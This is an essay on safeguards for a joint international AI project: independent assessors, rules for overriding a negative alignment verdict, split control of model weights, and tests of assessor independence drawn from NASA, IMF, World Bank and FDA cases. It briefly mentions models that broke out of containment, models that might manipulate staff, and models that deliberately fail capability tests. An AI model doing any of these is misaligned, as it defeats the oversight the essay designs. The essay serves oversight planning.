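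NASA also changed its arrangements only after people had died. A piece of foam struck the wing of the shuttle *Columbia* during launch in January 2003. Engineers asked for images of the wing, but managers didn't pursue the requests. The shuttle broke up on its return, killing seven astronauts. The accident board found that engineers had been expected to prove the shuttle unsafe, when managers should have had to prove it safe. After studying SUBSAFE, the board recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority, with its own funding and no responsibility for schedules, to control safety requirements and all waivers.

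NASA created such an authority, then reorganised it in 2006 as a network of engineers and safety officials across the agency. That June, the chief engineer and the chief safety officer declined to endorse the next shuttle launch because foam could still damage the vehicle. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, overrode them. The two officials did not appeal because the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. The flight went well. The separate authority did not stop the launch, but it put the objection on record and made one named official take responsibility for the risk.

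### Two American watchdogs short of people

Congress has also set up bodies that examine defence programmes from outside the offices that run them. In 1983 it created the Pentagon's office for operational testing, which judges whether weapons work in realistic conditions. The director reports to Congress and to the Secretary of Defense, without going through the officials who buy the weapons. A major programme can't normally enter full production until the office has reported on its tests. One of the office's earliest assessments contributed to the 1985 cancellation of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, on which the Army had spent about $1.8 billion.

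In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office from 94 staff to 46 and ended its support from contractors. He said a review had found redundant and non-essential work that the law did not require, and the Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. Critics, including Senator Jack Reed, replied that so few people could not properly oversee the testing of major weapons. Press reports noted that the cut came soon after the office had decided to oversee Golden Dome, a planned missile defence system, though the timing doesn't prove that this decision led to the cut.

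The cut left the office's legal duties in place, including reporting to Congress, but it now has about half the staff to follow more than 200 programmes. The office exists to check the armed services' own tests, so some duplication may well have existed, and a check will always look partly redundant when the original work is good. If the office's future reports contain fewer criticisms, Congress will find it hard to tell whether the weapons have improved or the testers have missed more.

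The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has a different weakness, which is that it can't order the Secretary of Energy to do anything. The Secretary must, however, publicly accept or reject its recommendations. Congress created the board in 1988 to examine the plants and laboratories that make and maintain nuclear weapons, after years of accidents and contamination there. In 1987 a House panel had accused the Energy Department of running a "failed safety program", as the Los Angeles Times' *Workers’ Lives Imperiled, House Panel Says* reported.

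The board should have five members and needs three for a quorum, which it no longer had in 2025. Its staff could still inspect sites and write reports, but without a quorum the board can't issue the formal recommendations that oblige the Secretary to respond. Vacancies alone removed this power, without anyone abolishing the board or disputing a finding. The United States similarly disabled the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body by blocking appointments.

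The board's own chairman proposed abolishing it in 2017, arguing that it was a relic of the Cold War and duplicated the Energy Department's oversight. In 2018 the department issued an order limiting the board's access to information and facilities, saying it wanted to clarify the two bodies' roles. Board members replied that the order conflicted with the law, and in 2019 Congress restored access by passing a law that confirmed the board's right to it. Congress cannot fill the board's empty seats, however, unless the president nominates someone.

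### Conditions for a finding to survive secrecy

A secret finding needs a second recipient who doesn't run the programme, has clearance to read the whole finding and has the power to act on it. At Sandia, a chance visit by a senator and a newspaper report did more than years of formal briefings. A joint AI project shouldn't depend on luck or leaks, so its technical body could send every negative alignment verdict to all the member governments and a small committee of cleared legislators at the same time as it tells the project's managers. Each recipient would have to reply in writing within, say, two weeks. The scale-up would stay on hold until all the replies were in and the governments had decided, so a government that wanted to proceed would gain nothing by failing to reply.

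The second recipient also needs staff who can understand the finding, and its posts must stay filled. If a legislature missed a deadline for filling its seats, an official the members had chosen in advance could appoint temporary replacements.

The records behind a finding must be hard to change. The technical body can do this simply by giving each log entry a *cryptographic hash*, a short code calculated from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash. Anyone who later altered an entry would change its hash and break the chain from that point on. Each member government would hold a copy of the log, so that nobody could quietly replace the whole thing. The body could also publish the latest hash every week. Outsiders would learn nothing about the contents, but if the log became public years later, they could check that a warning existed on the date claimed.

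Protecting a record after someone has entered it doesn't ensure that the entry was true. From 1985 to 2017, a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified strength and toughness results for more than 240 batches of steel, much of it for Navy submarines. She told investigators that she thought one of the required tests was stupid. The Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, required documentation, but this didn't expose the fraud because the documents looked complete. It was discovered when a colleague noticed altered test cards.

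Independent retesting would probably have exposed her sooner. If the Navy had retested a random 1% of batches at another laboratory, it would have had about a 91% chance of picking at least one of 240 false results. AI assessors should likewise repeat a random sample of the developers' tests on their own computers.

Dissenters need protection as well as somewhere to send their warnings. The American system for reviewing nuclear weapons usefully required safety groups to include minority views in their reports. Stevens counts about 50 minority opinions in the first fifteen years, more than 90% of them from the only civilian with a vote. The best-known concerned the Navy's Polaris missile. In 1970 Richard Shay of the Atomic Energy Commission joined two military members in warning that a knowledgeable sailor could tamper with the missile's launch circuits. The other two later withdrew their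 support. Shay persisted, and a demonstration showed how easily someone could get through the metal shield around the circuits. The Navy had to make changes that cost millions of dollars, and Shay received a pay rise.

Gordon Moe, a contractor who led a 1988 review of weapons safety and then pressed the case about the SRAM, fared worse. Stevens believes that Moe's persistence displeased the military clients on whom his firm depended, and Moe left the firm. The rule that protected the text of minority opinions could not protect a contractor's career.

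Since 2012, American rules have forbidden officials to revoke a clearance in retaliation for a warning sent through approved channels. The motive is hard to prove because the agency that revokes the clearance usually holds the evidence. Some proposals for a joint AI project already include channels for dissent, and such a project could also reverse the burden of proof. If someone lost access within two years of filing a dissent, a security-cleared tribunal outside the project would restore it unless the project proved that the reason was unrelated to the dissent. If there was evidence of spying, the project could suspend access immediately, but the dissent would still go to the second recipient, and another assessor would take over the dissenter's work.

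## Assembling the safeguards for a joint AI project

Protecting dissenters, records and budgets only helps if the technical body's verdict can influence decisions. As of December 2026, no body seems able to issue a negative alignment verdict that binds a government. Some experts can examine frontier models and some can issue official warnings, but governments and companies are mostly free to proceed anyway.

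### What exists so far

The European Union's AI Act provides for a scientific panel, which the European Commission describes as an advisory body of 60 independent experts. The European Commission's *Article 90* allows the panel to send a reasoned alert to the Commission's AI Office if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at Union level. A simple majority of the panel can decide to send one, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). The Commission may then use its powers to investigate, but it doesn't have to.

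This procedure would work poorly for a negative alignment verdict, because missing evidence is hard to present as a concrete, identifiable risk. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and governments could probably describe much of a joint project that way.

The experts took up their posts in June 2026 and have since suggested questions for the AI Office to ask OpenAI and Anthropic about models that broke out of containment. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, an account of their November discussions, mentions no alert.

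The United States relies on promises from AI companies. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the White House accord of 29 September, in which six American AI companies signed voluntary safety commitments. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up one of the accord's terms as "police yourselves". President Trump also plans a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

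In December the companies agreed on dates for their safety measures. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each will form an internal safety team and hire its own external auditor by the end of the year, and have minimum internal standards in place a month later. They set no deadline for the auditors to finish, and even a damning audit wouldn't oblige anyone to stop a training run.

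Some proposals would give experts more power. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests that regulators might eventually approve frontier training runs in advance, as they do rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes letting an international network of AI safety institutes pause development if the risks were unacceptable. But in a joint project the developer would be a group of governments, so a plan has to specify what happens when one of them rejects the experts' judgment.

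### A halt that one government can weaken

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement of November 2025 has unusually specific rules for handling disagreement between governments, which a joint project could easily copy. The agreement provides for a halt, so it includes no joint project and no equivalent of a scale-up. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, slightly less than some models near the frontier used in mid-2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval, and smaller ones would not.

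The draft by Scher and colleagues puts an Executive Council in charge, with the United States and China as its first members. The council appoints the director-general of the technical body for four years, renewable once, and can recall that person early. Its members fund the regular budget, and each can veto the technical body's decisions. The council acts by consensus, so a recall would probably require both governments to agree. But either government alone could refuse a second term or block the next budget, which gives a director-general good reason not to annoy either one.

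Suppose the technical body concludes that training runs of a permitted size have become dangerous. The effect depends on what it is trying to stop:

| | A run that hasn't started | The limit on the size of runs | A run already under way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | One country's inspector refuses approval, so the run can't start | The director-general lowers the limit at once | The technical body orders a pause |
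| Day 30 | The run is still on hold | The lower limit lapses unless both governments approve it | The pause continues unless a government has vetoed it |
| After | The run stays on hold until both inspectors approve | The old limit applies again | The run continues if there was a veto |

A new run needs written approval from both the American and Chinese inspectors at the training site, so it can't start if they disagree. But an emergency limit expires after 30 days if the two sides disagree. As the draft is worded, either government can also end a pause by vetoing the technical body's decision to order it. If a model behaved alarmingly during an approved run, one government could therefore insist on finishing the run.

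If a lowered limit on training lapses, the inspectors can still reduce the harm by refusing individual runs. They cannot block activities for which the draft requires no approval. The director-general can also use the emergency power to reduce the size of chip cluster that owners may run unmonitored, or to widen the ban on dangerous research. If either change lapsed, the activities it had covered would become legal again.

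Tightening is also the change such an agreement would need most often. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold every year. At that rate, after three years a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what once took 2.7 × 10²⁵. Their ban on research is meant to slow this trend, but if it only partly works, a fixed limit becomes looser every year.

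The drafters could fix this by keeping a tightened limit in force until both governments voted to relax it. One government could then hold the other to a mistaken limit, but it would have to follow the same limit.

### Three plans for a power to stop

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes that Congress authorise a board of technical experts to allow or forbid the most important steps in a project run by the US government alone. The engineers would have to present a *safety case*, a structured argument backed by evidence that the next step is safe, at four points: before training a model, after the first stage of training, before using the model inside the project, and before giving it wider access. Each time, they would need a supermajority of the board to proceed, so a board that couldn't agree would stop the project.

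Any member of the technical staff, however junior, who suspected an extreme and imminent danger could also have a designated colleague halt the run. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. The colleague would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Someone with a less urgent concern could take it to a review panel through a representative, remain anonymous, and appeal if the panel dismissed it.

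The plan's method for appointing the board is less reassuring. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which lost its quorum in 2025 because of vacancies. A president could empty the AI board too, but that would stop the president's own project, because an empty board couldn't approve anything. A president would more likely fill the seats with people eager to approve. In a joint project, an act of Congress would bind only one member, and Congress could repeal it.

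Forethought's international project would include several governments but no board of this kind. Its draft treaty provides for an expert committee, but only to decide, if necessary, when the project has reached AGI. Deploying a model requires a two-thirds majority, but starting a training run isn't on the list of major decisions, so the United States, with 52% of the votes, could presumably start one alone. A responsible scaling policy, which members would also adopt by a two-thirds majority, might restrict training, but the draft doesn't specify its contents. The partners' most definite protection is that the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches in the data centres.

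*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing a supervisor inside each laboratory, with an employee's access and the authority to forbid a short, published list of actions, such as starting a run above a stated size or letting AI agents operate outside a test environment. All the laboratories would pay into a common fund for the supervisors, so that no laboratory paid its own supervisor. Anyone who overrode a supervisor would have to put their name and reason on the public record.

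They also propose a separate independent body with much less power. It would read the laboratories' public accounts of who can stop what and announce which were adequate. It would not inspect models or halt anything. However, their rules for a later stage would let it extend a supervisor's emergency stop, which is inconsistent with that limit. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in laboratories keeping such records.

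Rosenbacke and colleagues propose starting with a contract between the laboratory and its supervisor, which they admit "binds least when it matters most". A laboratory facing an order to stop could withdraw or move the work elsewhere. A government in a joint project could do the same, and has more ways to do it.

### A combined design

A joint project could take its default rule from Hastings-Woodhouse, its membership and split hardware from Forethought, and its pooled funding and named overrides from Rosenbacke and colleagues. Suppose it has the nine founding governments that Forethought suggests: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Its treaty might work like this:

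1. Before any testing, the governments fix the acceptance threshold, the rule for doubt and the definition of a scale-up. Later changes apply only from the next system.
2. The assessors estimate the risk. A scale-up needs a positive finding, which means that the upper end of their estimate is below the threshold. If the finding is negative, late or missing, the run doesn't start.
3. The assessors send the finding to all nine governments, the project's managers and a committee of cleared legislators at the same moment.
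4. Governments that want to override it wait 60 days and then vote by name. They need six of the nine governments and two-thirds of the weighted votes, and they must publish reasons that a court can test.
5. A director with one fixed term signs the findings. Only an independent tribunal can remove the director, a protection that follows the reasoning in Bustani's case.
6. Each year the members pay for the assessors' work five years ahead.

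Under Forethought's weighting, no override could pass without the United States, because the other members together have at most 48% of the votes. The United States would also need five partners, so any four other members, however small, could block an override.

If the treaty forbade overrides altogether, a government that was certain it had to proceed would have more reason to leave and build the system alone. A slow and public override gives that government something to try first, while the other members can still see what it is doing. If it can't find five partners among its allies, it may also learn that its case is weaker than it thought.

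A sixty-day wait would use up about a third of a six-month lead over a rival, but it gives the members time to run further tests, question the intelligence about the rival, and perhaps talk to the rival directly. There should be no emergency exception for starting a run, because a government in a hurry will always see an emergency. The project could still allow emergency stops, under Hastings-Woodhouse's rule that any technical employee can trigger one.

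Overrides could still become a habit, as they did on the World Heritage Committee. Rosenbacke and colleagues use the term *review debt* for questions about one generation of models that remain open when developers start on the next. The treaty could limit this debt by barring a second override until the assessors had finished examining the system that resulted from the first.

Each of the eight routes of pressure meets at least one safeguard in this design, though none of them is completely closed:

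| Route of pressure | Main safeguard | What a government could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Shape the question | Threshold and rule for doubt fixed before testing | Argue for lenient ones when the treaty is written |
| Choose or remove people | One fixed term, with removal only by a tribunal | Back sympathetic candidates for each vacancy |
| Withhold money | Five years' funding in advance | Stop paying and wait |
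| Withhold evidence | Missing evidence raises the upper estimate | Supply a flattering selection |
| Delay the finding | No run without a finding | Use delay to hold the others back |
| Keep it secret | Delivery to everyone at once | Persuade the recipients to stay quiet |
| Override it openly | Six governments, 60 days, published reasons | Press small partners for their votes |
| Leave | Shared keys and scattered data centres | Seize the hardware on its own soil |

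The routes of pressure interact. If a government stopped paying in year one because it expected to dislike the findings in year three, the assessors would still have money, but they would know that their posts might disappear in year six. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that no contributor to their independent body should provide more than 20% of its funds. With the same limit here, the United States' share of the funding would be far smaller than its share of the votes, and the other eight members could more easily cover the gap if it stopped paying.

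Sending a finding to everyone at once is technically easy. Hastings-Woodhouse describes an American system for urgent intelligence, set up in 1959, that sends a warning to the president and other senior officials simultaneously. In its first year it cut the average time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A similar system for AI findings would leave managers no time to edit a warning on its way up.

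The safeguards are weakest against pressure on small partners. A government that relies on the United States for its defence, or on the project for access to advanced AI, may find it hard to vote against an override. A secret ballot would protect it from retaliation, but would also hide who was responsible for an override. The treaty could instead guarantee every member the same access to the project's models however it votes, and let the court suspend an override if a member showed that another had threatened it.

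### What splitting physical control adds

A legal rule against starting a run does little if one government has the computers, the model and everyone who can operate them. Forethought would therefore put half of the project's computing power in the United States and half in the other founding countries. It would also encrypt the *model weights*, the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone would need to run or improve it. Each founding member would hold part of the key, and decrypting the weights would require two-thirds of them (six of the nine) to agree.

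A standard method called *Shamir's secret sharing* can do this. Two points determine a straight line, but a line through only one known point could cross the vertical axis at any height. If the key is the height where the line crosses the axis and each government receives one point on the line, any two governments can recover the key together. To require six governments, the project would use a curve that takes six points to determine, so five governments that pooled their points would still know nothing about the key.

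This lets the members enforce the voting rule themselves. The treaty could forbid governments from releasing their shares for a scale-up unless the assessors have issued a positive finding or the members have passed a valid override. If the leading state ignored the vote, it would need five other governments to break the rule with it.

The encryption protects stored weights much better than weights in use. Chips normally work on decrypted numbers during training, so a host that stormed a data centre at that stage might capture a usable model. The members could reduce this risk by building chips that stop working unless they receive new permission every day. But these controls would have to withstand engineers with physical access to the chips and plenty of time. Scher and colleagues also think remote technical checks on chips are at an early stage.

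Hastings-Woodhouse would protect the model from theft by cutting the data centres off from outside networks, which rules out kill switches operated from abroad. Even the president would have to send a shutdown order through a designated person on the site. The project could have both protections if each founding member stationed its own operators inside every data centre, much as Scher and colleagues would post inspectors at training sites. The host's soldiers could still remove the operators, but the operators' governments would soon know.

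A switch that stops the whole project also lets any member sabotage it or hold it to ransom. A milder version would let each government disable only the chips on its own territory. If the eight partners together hosted half the project's computing power in equal shares, each could switch off about 6% of the total. That is too little for blackmail, but all eight would have to switch off their chips to halve the project's capacity.

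### If the host seizes the hardware or leaves

Suppose the United States loses a vote on an override, takes over the data centres on its soil and captures the weights. It then has half of the project's chips. If speed is proportional to the number of chips, a run that would have taken three months takes six. The delay is useful, but the American government could shorten it by requisitioning private data centres. The other members' protection therefore depends on monitoring large clusters outside the project too. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, for instance, owners would have to declare any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

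The partners could refuse to supply the parts for new chips. Belfield points out that many steps in making AI chips depend on only one to three companies, whereas each item on the international control list for nuclear exports has between six and 59 manufacturers. Forethought chose four of the founding members for their place in this supply chain. But the host's existing chips will keep working for years, so an embargo is a weak threat against a government that wants to finish one training run now.

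Scher and colleagues accept a similar weakness in their own plan. A country that kept its chips could break the agreement quickly, whereas rebuilding dismantled chips and factories might take a decade or more. They hope strong verification and the will to enforce the rules would be enough. They also note that chips gathered in a few known places are easier to disable, and that the threat of disabling them could deter a violator. That threat might work between rivals, but it is hard to imagine Canada or the Netherlands disabling an American data centre by force.

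The project's treaty should still set rules for leaving. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a country leave with three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. A joint AI project could require a year's notice, during which the safety rules would continue to apply. A departing member would give up its share of the key and any right to copies of the weights, and the other members would replace the key so the old share no longer worked.

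A determined host with enough chips of its own could ignore all of these safeguards. Physical control gives the partners some warning and perhaps a few extra months, and it means the host would have to seize allies' property publicly rather than breach the agreement quietly. In the payoff model, these effects add to the penalty for an override, and they may deter a government that is only slightly tempted. The partners could get more protection by putting less of the hardware in the United States, but Forethought proposes putting half there because it doubts that the United States would join on worse terms.

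### Whether the experts would have too much power

Hastings-Woodhouse's board would both choose how much risk to accept, which is a political decision, and judge whether a system met that limit. A serious objection is that a few unelected assessors could hold up the most valuable project in the world, and voters in the member countries couldn't remove them.

In the combined design, governments set the threshold and can override the finding, so the assessors control only the estimate. The assessors still have some discretion over doubtful evidence, and a reason to be too strict. People will blame them if they approve a system that causes a disaster, but few will notice if they keep a safe system on hold.

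Assessors can be held to some account for their estimates without letting governments dictate them. Each negative finding could list the evidence that would change it, so that engineers would know what to work on and outsiders could see if the assessors kept changing their requirements. Rosenbacke and colleagues also want supervisors to record their decisions not to act, because of what happened at Credit Suisse. The Swiss financial regulator had worried about the bank for years and had used many of its powers, but not the strongest, before the bank collapsed in 2023. The researchers concede that there is "no last checker", since someone would then have to watch whoever reviews the supervisor.

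### The cost of a wrong "no"

Most negative verdicts might well be wrong, in the sense that the system would have been safe. If 20 of 1,000 planned systems were dangerous, and assessors gave a negative verdict to 80% of the dangerous ones and 20% of the safe ones, they would stop 16 dangerous systems and 196 safe ones. About 92% of their negative verdicts would then be wrong.

Stopping the 16 dangerous systems may be worth delaying the 196 safe ones. At the payoff model's illustrative values, with an even chance that a rival gets there first, the benefit is more than twice the harm from delay. The balance shifts if dangerous systems are much rarer, if delay does more harm, or if the rival builds a dangerous system anyway.

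The design could also produce far more refusals than this. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK AI Security Institute's view that evaluations cannot currently serve as a "certification" of safety. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks engineers may be able to train a very advanced model before they can produce a watertight safety case for it, and concludes that pauses are likely. If so, a rule that requires a positive finding comes close to the halt that Scher and colleagues want, at least for a while. Governments should know this when they sign, because a member that expected quick approval would soon look for a way to leave the agreement.

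Some systems might be approved because they are too weak to do much harm. Scholefield and colleagues cite Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, though one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. Assessors can use this to approve a modest scale-up without proving that the system is aligned. The method works less well as models improve, and it doesn't work if a model can deliberately fail the test.

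A negative finding also needn't stop the project's other work. Members could keep using models the assessors had already cleared, including for alignment research. Scher and colleagues would likewise preserve access to existing AI, though they acknowledge that their halt would forgo benefits, impose costs on industry and markets, and give up the American lead. A joint project that stopped for a few months would face the same losses on a smaller scale. The engineers could use the time to gather the evidence listed in the finding, and the assessors should have to review it promptly, perhaps within the same sixty days that governments must wait before an override.

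## Checking whether the independence is real

Once a joint AI project is running, its members will want to know whether the safeguards work. The most obvious measure is how often governments override a negative alignment verdict. A high rate at least shows that the experts kept disagreeing with the governments, as they did over European catch limits and the World Heritage List. But a low rate proves little, because governments have no need to override a technical body that already adjusts its verdicts to what they want.

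Suppose engineers propose ten systems and six deserve a negative verdict. An honest body issues all six, and governments override four of them. A timid body guesses which four the governments would insist on, finds reasons to pass them, and issues only two negative verdicts, which the governments accept. The same systems go ahead either way, but the honest body has an override rate of 67% and the timid one a rate of zero. With the timid body, members who might have voted against an override never learn there was anything to vote on. WHO's internal messages about Ebola in 2014 suggest that this kind of self-censorship doesn't require an order or a threat.

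Even if the assessors are honest, there will be too few decisions to learn much from. If governments override a share *r* of negative verdicts, the chance of seeing no overrides in *n* verdicts is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence:

| Negative verdicts, none overridden | The true override rate could be as high as |
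|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A project that received one negative verdict a year would need three decades to bring the upper limit down to 10%. The calculation also assumes that every verdict is equally tempting to override. Governments might follow five verdicts that were easy to accept and override the sixth because a rival is close behind.

### Errors that follow political interest

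A better test is whether a body's mistakes tend to favour powerful governments. Economists have applied this test to the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble and publishes growth and inflation forecasts for most countries. Governments like optimistic forecasts, especially before elections. The United States held about 17% of the IMF's votes in the 2000s, enough to block major decisions.

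*The political economy of IMF forecasts* (Dreher, Marchesi and Vreeland, 2008) used data on up to 157 countries from 1999 to 2005. It subtracted what happened each year from the IMF's forecast of the previous autumn. It tested whether these errors were related to how often a country voted with the United States in the UN General Assembly, while allowing for other influences such as the country's debts to the IMF and its exchange rate policy.

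They found that countries that voted with the United States more often tended to get more optimistic growth forecasts. In their more conservative analysis, a country that voted with the United States half the time got a forecast about 0.7 percentage points higher, relative to the outcome, than one that did so a fifth of the time. For inflation, the effect appeared mainly before elections. Kenya, which voted with the United States 21% of the time, had an election coming in 2002. The model predicted that the IMF would overestimate Kenya's inflation by 2.7 points. The actual overestimate was 3.0 points, when inflation was only 2%. For France in 2001, the model predicted an underestimate of 1.8 points, and the actual underestimate was 0.7 points.

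The evidence is mixed, though. The growth result barely reached the weakest usual level of statistical significance in that analysis, and it reversed in one version that left out financially risky countries. Temporary members of the UN Security Council, whose votes the United States might want to reward, did not get clearly better forecasts. Dreher and colleagues also found signs that the IMF was protecting itself, since countries that owed it more got lower inflation forecasts in some analyses. They stress that statistics like these can't show whether anyone adjusted a particular forecast on purpose.

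Later work points more towards the IMF's own lending. In 2014 its Independent Evaluation Office found that short-term forecasts for countries in lending programmes were mostly unbiased, but tended to be too optimistic in high-profile cases with exceptionally large loans. Pressure on forecasters that grows with the stakes would produce this pattern, although such countries are also harder to forecast.

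A joint AI project won't have 157 countries to compare, and nobody can check an estimated 2% chance of catastrophe against a single outcome. But its assessors could make hundreds of smaller predictions about each system, such as how often it will break a particular rule in the first month of use. Outsiders could later check whether the errors favoured systems from the leading state's laboratories. They could also give the same test results to two panels of assessors and change only the name of the laboratory. If the panels' estimates differed consistently, something other than the evidence would be affecting them.

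### How China stayed in 78th place

Sometimes the pressure on a report is evident only in the drafts. The World Bank's annual *Doing Business* report ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. China ranked 78th in both the 2017 and 2018 editions, but before the 2018 edition was published, the staff had finished a version that ranked China 85th.

The law firm WilmerHale investigated for the bank's board. According to its report, *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), the bank's leaders were negotiating a capital increase in October 2017 and needed China's support. Chinese officials had complained repeatedly about China's ranking. The following April, governments endorsed $13 billion of new paid-in capital, according to Impakter.

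On 16 October a manager approved the report for printing. The next day, aides to the bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, asked the team to test adding Hong Kong's data to China's, which would have lifted China to 70th. Kristalina Georgieva, then the bank's chief executive, rejected this idea for political reasons and asked for another solution. The head of the research department advised publishing the real numbers. Instead, a few of the report's managers worked with Simeon Djankov, an adviser to Georgieva, to find data they could plausibly change. They altered three items, including the score for a law on which experts disagreed, and China returned to 78th.

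Those involved dispute parts of this account. In a statement quoted in Devex's *The World Bank's Doing Business scandal*, Georgieva wrote that she disagreed "fundamentally with the findings and interpretations" about her role. Kim said aides might have mistaken his wish to be informed for an instruction, and the investigators found no proof that he had ordered improper changes. Djankov denied taking part, but the investigators had an email in which he approved the altered report. The investigators also said their account didn't imply misconduct by Chinese officials.

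Staff did not report the irregularities internally until June 2020. The World Bank then paused the report and, after several reviews, discontinued it in September 2021 (World Bank 2021). By then Georgieva had become head of the IMF. The IMF's board reviewed the allegations and announced in October that the evidence did not conclusively show she had acted improperly, and she kept the job.

For a technical body, the most important part of the case is probably how long employees stayed silent. Employees told Machen and colleagues that they couldn't challenge an order from the top without risking their jobs. Many also feared Djankov, who later managed the team, and they raised their concerns only after he had left the bank. People on short-term contracts were especially vulnerable, because some would have lost the right to stay in the United States.

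Each change was also defensible on its own, so an auditor who examined them separately might have accepted all three. They were suspicious because the managers had looked for changes after seeing the result, and all three helped the same country. In the 2020 edition, Djankov brought forward a change of method after learning that it would lower Azerbaijan's score. Staff thought this broke the rules, but nobody could produce a written rule against it.

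An AI project should therefore keep every draft and record who changed it, when and why. Outside auditors could then review all the assessors' findings, which will be few enough to make this practical. WilmerHale had to collect about five million documents and interview more than three dozen people, nearly four years after the events. An audit within a month would be much easier, though auditors would still have trouble detecting pressure that officials applied in person before anyone wrote a draft.

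### When the experts vote before the decision

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers a third kind of evidence, because its advisory committees usually vote in public before it decides on a medicine. The FDA doesn't have to follow these votes. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covers 409 committee meetings from 2010 to 2021 and reports that the FDA's actions matched 88% of the votes that could be compared with them.

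That average hides the direction of the disagreements, which also depends on when one looks. These are the figures for new drugs:

| When measured | FDA had not approved despite a favourable vote | FDA had approved despite an unfavourable vote |
|---|---|---|
| One year after the vote | 22 of 149 (15%) | 8 of 66 (12%) |
| November 2022 | 5 of 147 (3%) | 20 of 60 (33%) |

After a year, the FDA looks about equally likely to depart from its advisers in either direction. By November 2022, it looks much more willing to approve what they had opposed. Some of this shift is reasonable, because companies often supplied new evidence after the vote, but the FDA seldom asked the committee to review it. Fierce Biotech's *FDA goes against AdComm votes 22% of the time, study finds* describes an earlier study of votes from 2008 to 2015, which found that the FDA was usually stricter than its advisers when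 they disagreed.

High agreement between advisers and the FDA doesn't necessarily mean that the advisers had much influence. Daval and colleagues point out that advisers may predict what the FDA is going to do, or that the FDA may set up a committee to favour the decision it wants. The votes are also an imperfect standard of independence. *Patient and Consumer Reps on FDA Advisory Committees Frequently Tied to Pharma-Funded* (Millman, 2026) describes a study which found that many committee members who are supposed to represent patients and consumers had ties to groups that drug companies fund.

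Since 2025, the bigger change has been in how often the FDA consults its advisory committees. BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* cites a count by the investment bank Jefferies in which the FDA departed from three of seven votes (43%) that year, up from 16% from 2020 to 2024. Two of the three were approvals after a negative vote. The increase could be due to chance, since an unchanged 16% rate would still give about a 9% chance of three or more departures in seven votes.

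The fall in meetings is harder to explain by chance. *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the FDA held 14 meetings across all its committees in 2025, down from 38 the year before. Officials called the meetings slow and costly, and the FDA cancelled some that companies had already prepared for. Three officials also said that the White House now had to approve new committee members, a job career staff used to handle.

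Meetings became more frequent again in the summer of 2026. *This Week at FDA* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reported that in July one committee voted 9 to 3 against a treatment for muscular dystrophy and 10 to 3 for a melanoma treatment that the FDA had rejected twice. The FDA approved the melanoma treatment within days. But *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner* (Gardner, 2026) reported on 1 December that the agency had yet another temporary head, so the revival may not last.

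More meetings don't guarantee more independence either. Another panel that July narrowly supported wider use of four peptides that Kennedy, the health secretary, had championed. Fidler (2026), in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*, noted the lack of substantial evidence that they were safe or effective. If the FDA lifts its restrictions, that will count in the statistics as another case of the agency following its advisers.

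An AI project could make this comparison more informative by having each assessor submit a sealed estimate of the risk before discussing it with anyone. Auditors would later compare the estimates with the published finding, and the finding with the governments' decision. If most of the sealed estimates were above the risk threshold but the published finding was below it, the members should ask why. The auditors should also count scale-ups that went ahead without any finding, because otherwise a government could make the record look better by requesting fewer findings.

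### Warning signs

These tests are all slow, so members also need signs they can check each month. The cut-offs below are judgements, and members should jointly set their own before the first assessment.

| Sign | What would be alarming | A possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Softened drafts | The verdict or estimate becomes milder after a manager or government sees it, and the log shows no new evidence | A reviewer found a real mistake |
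| Requests to reconsider | A second request about the same finding, or any request that identifies no new evidence | The engineers have just finished a relevant test |
| Late payments | A member that usually pays on time is 90 days late after an adverse finding | A budget dispute at home has delayed all its payments |
| Unexplained departures | Two people who worked on negative verdicts leave within a year, or one leaves under an agreement not to talk to auditors | A laboratory offered them more money |
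| Changed thresholds | Any change that applies to a system whose results are already in | None, since the change can wait for the next system |

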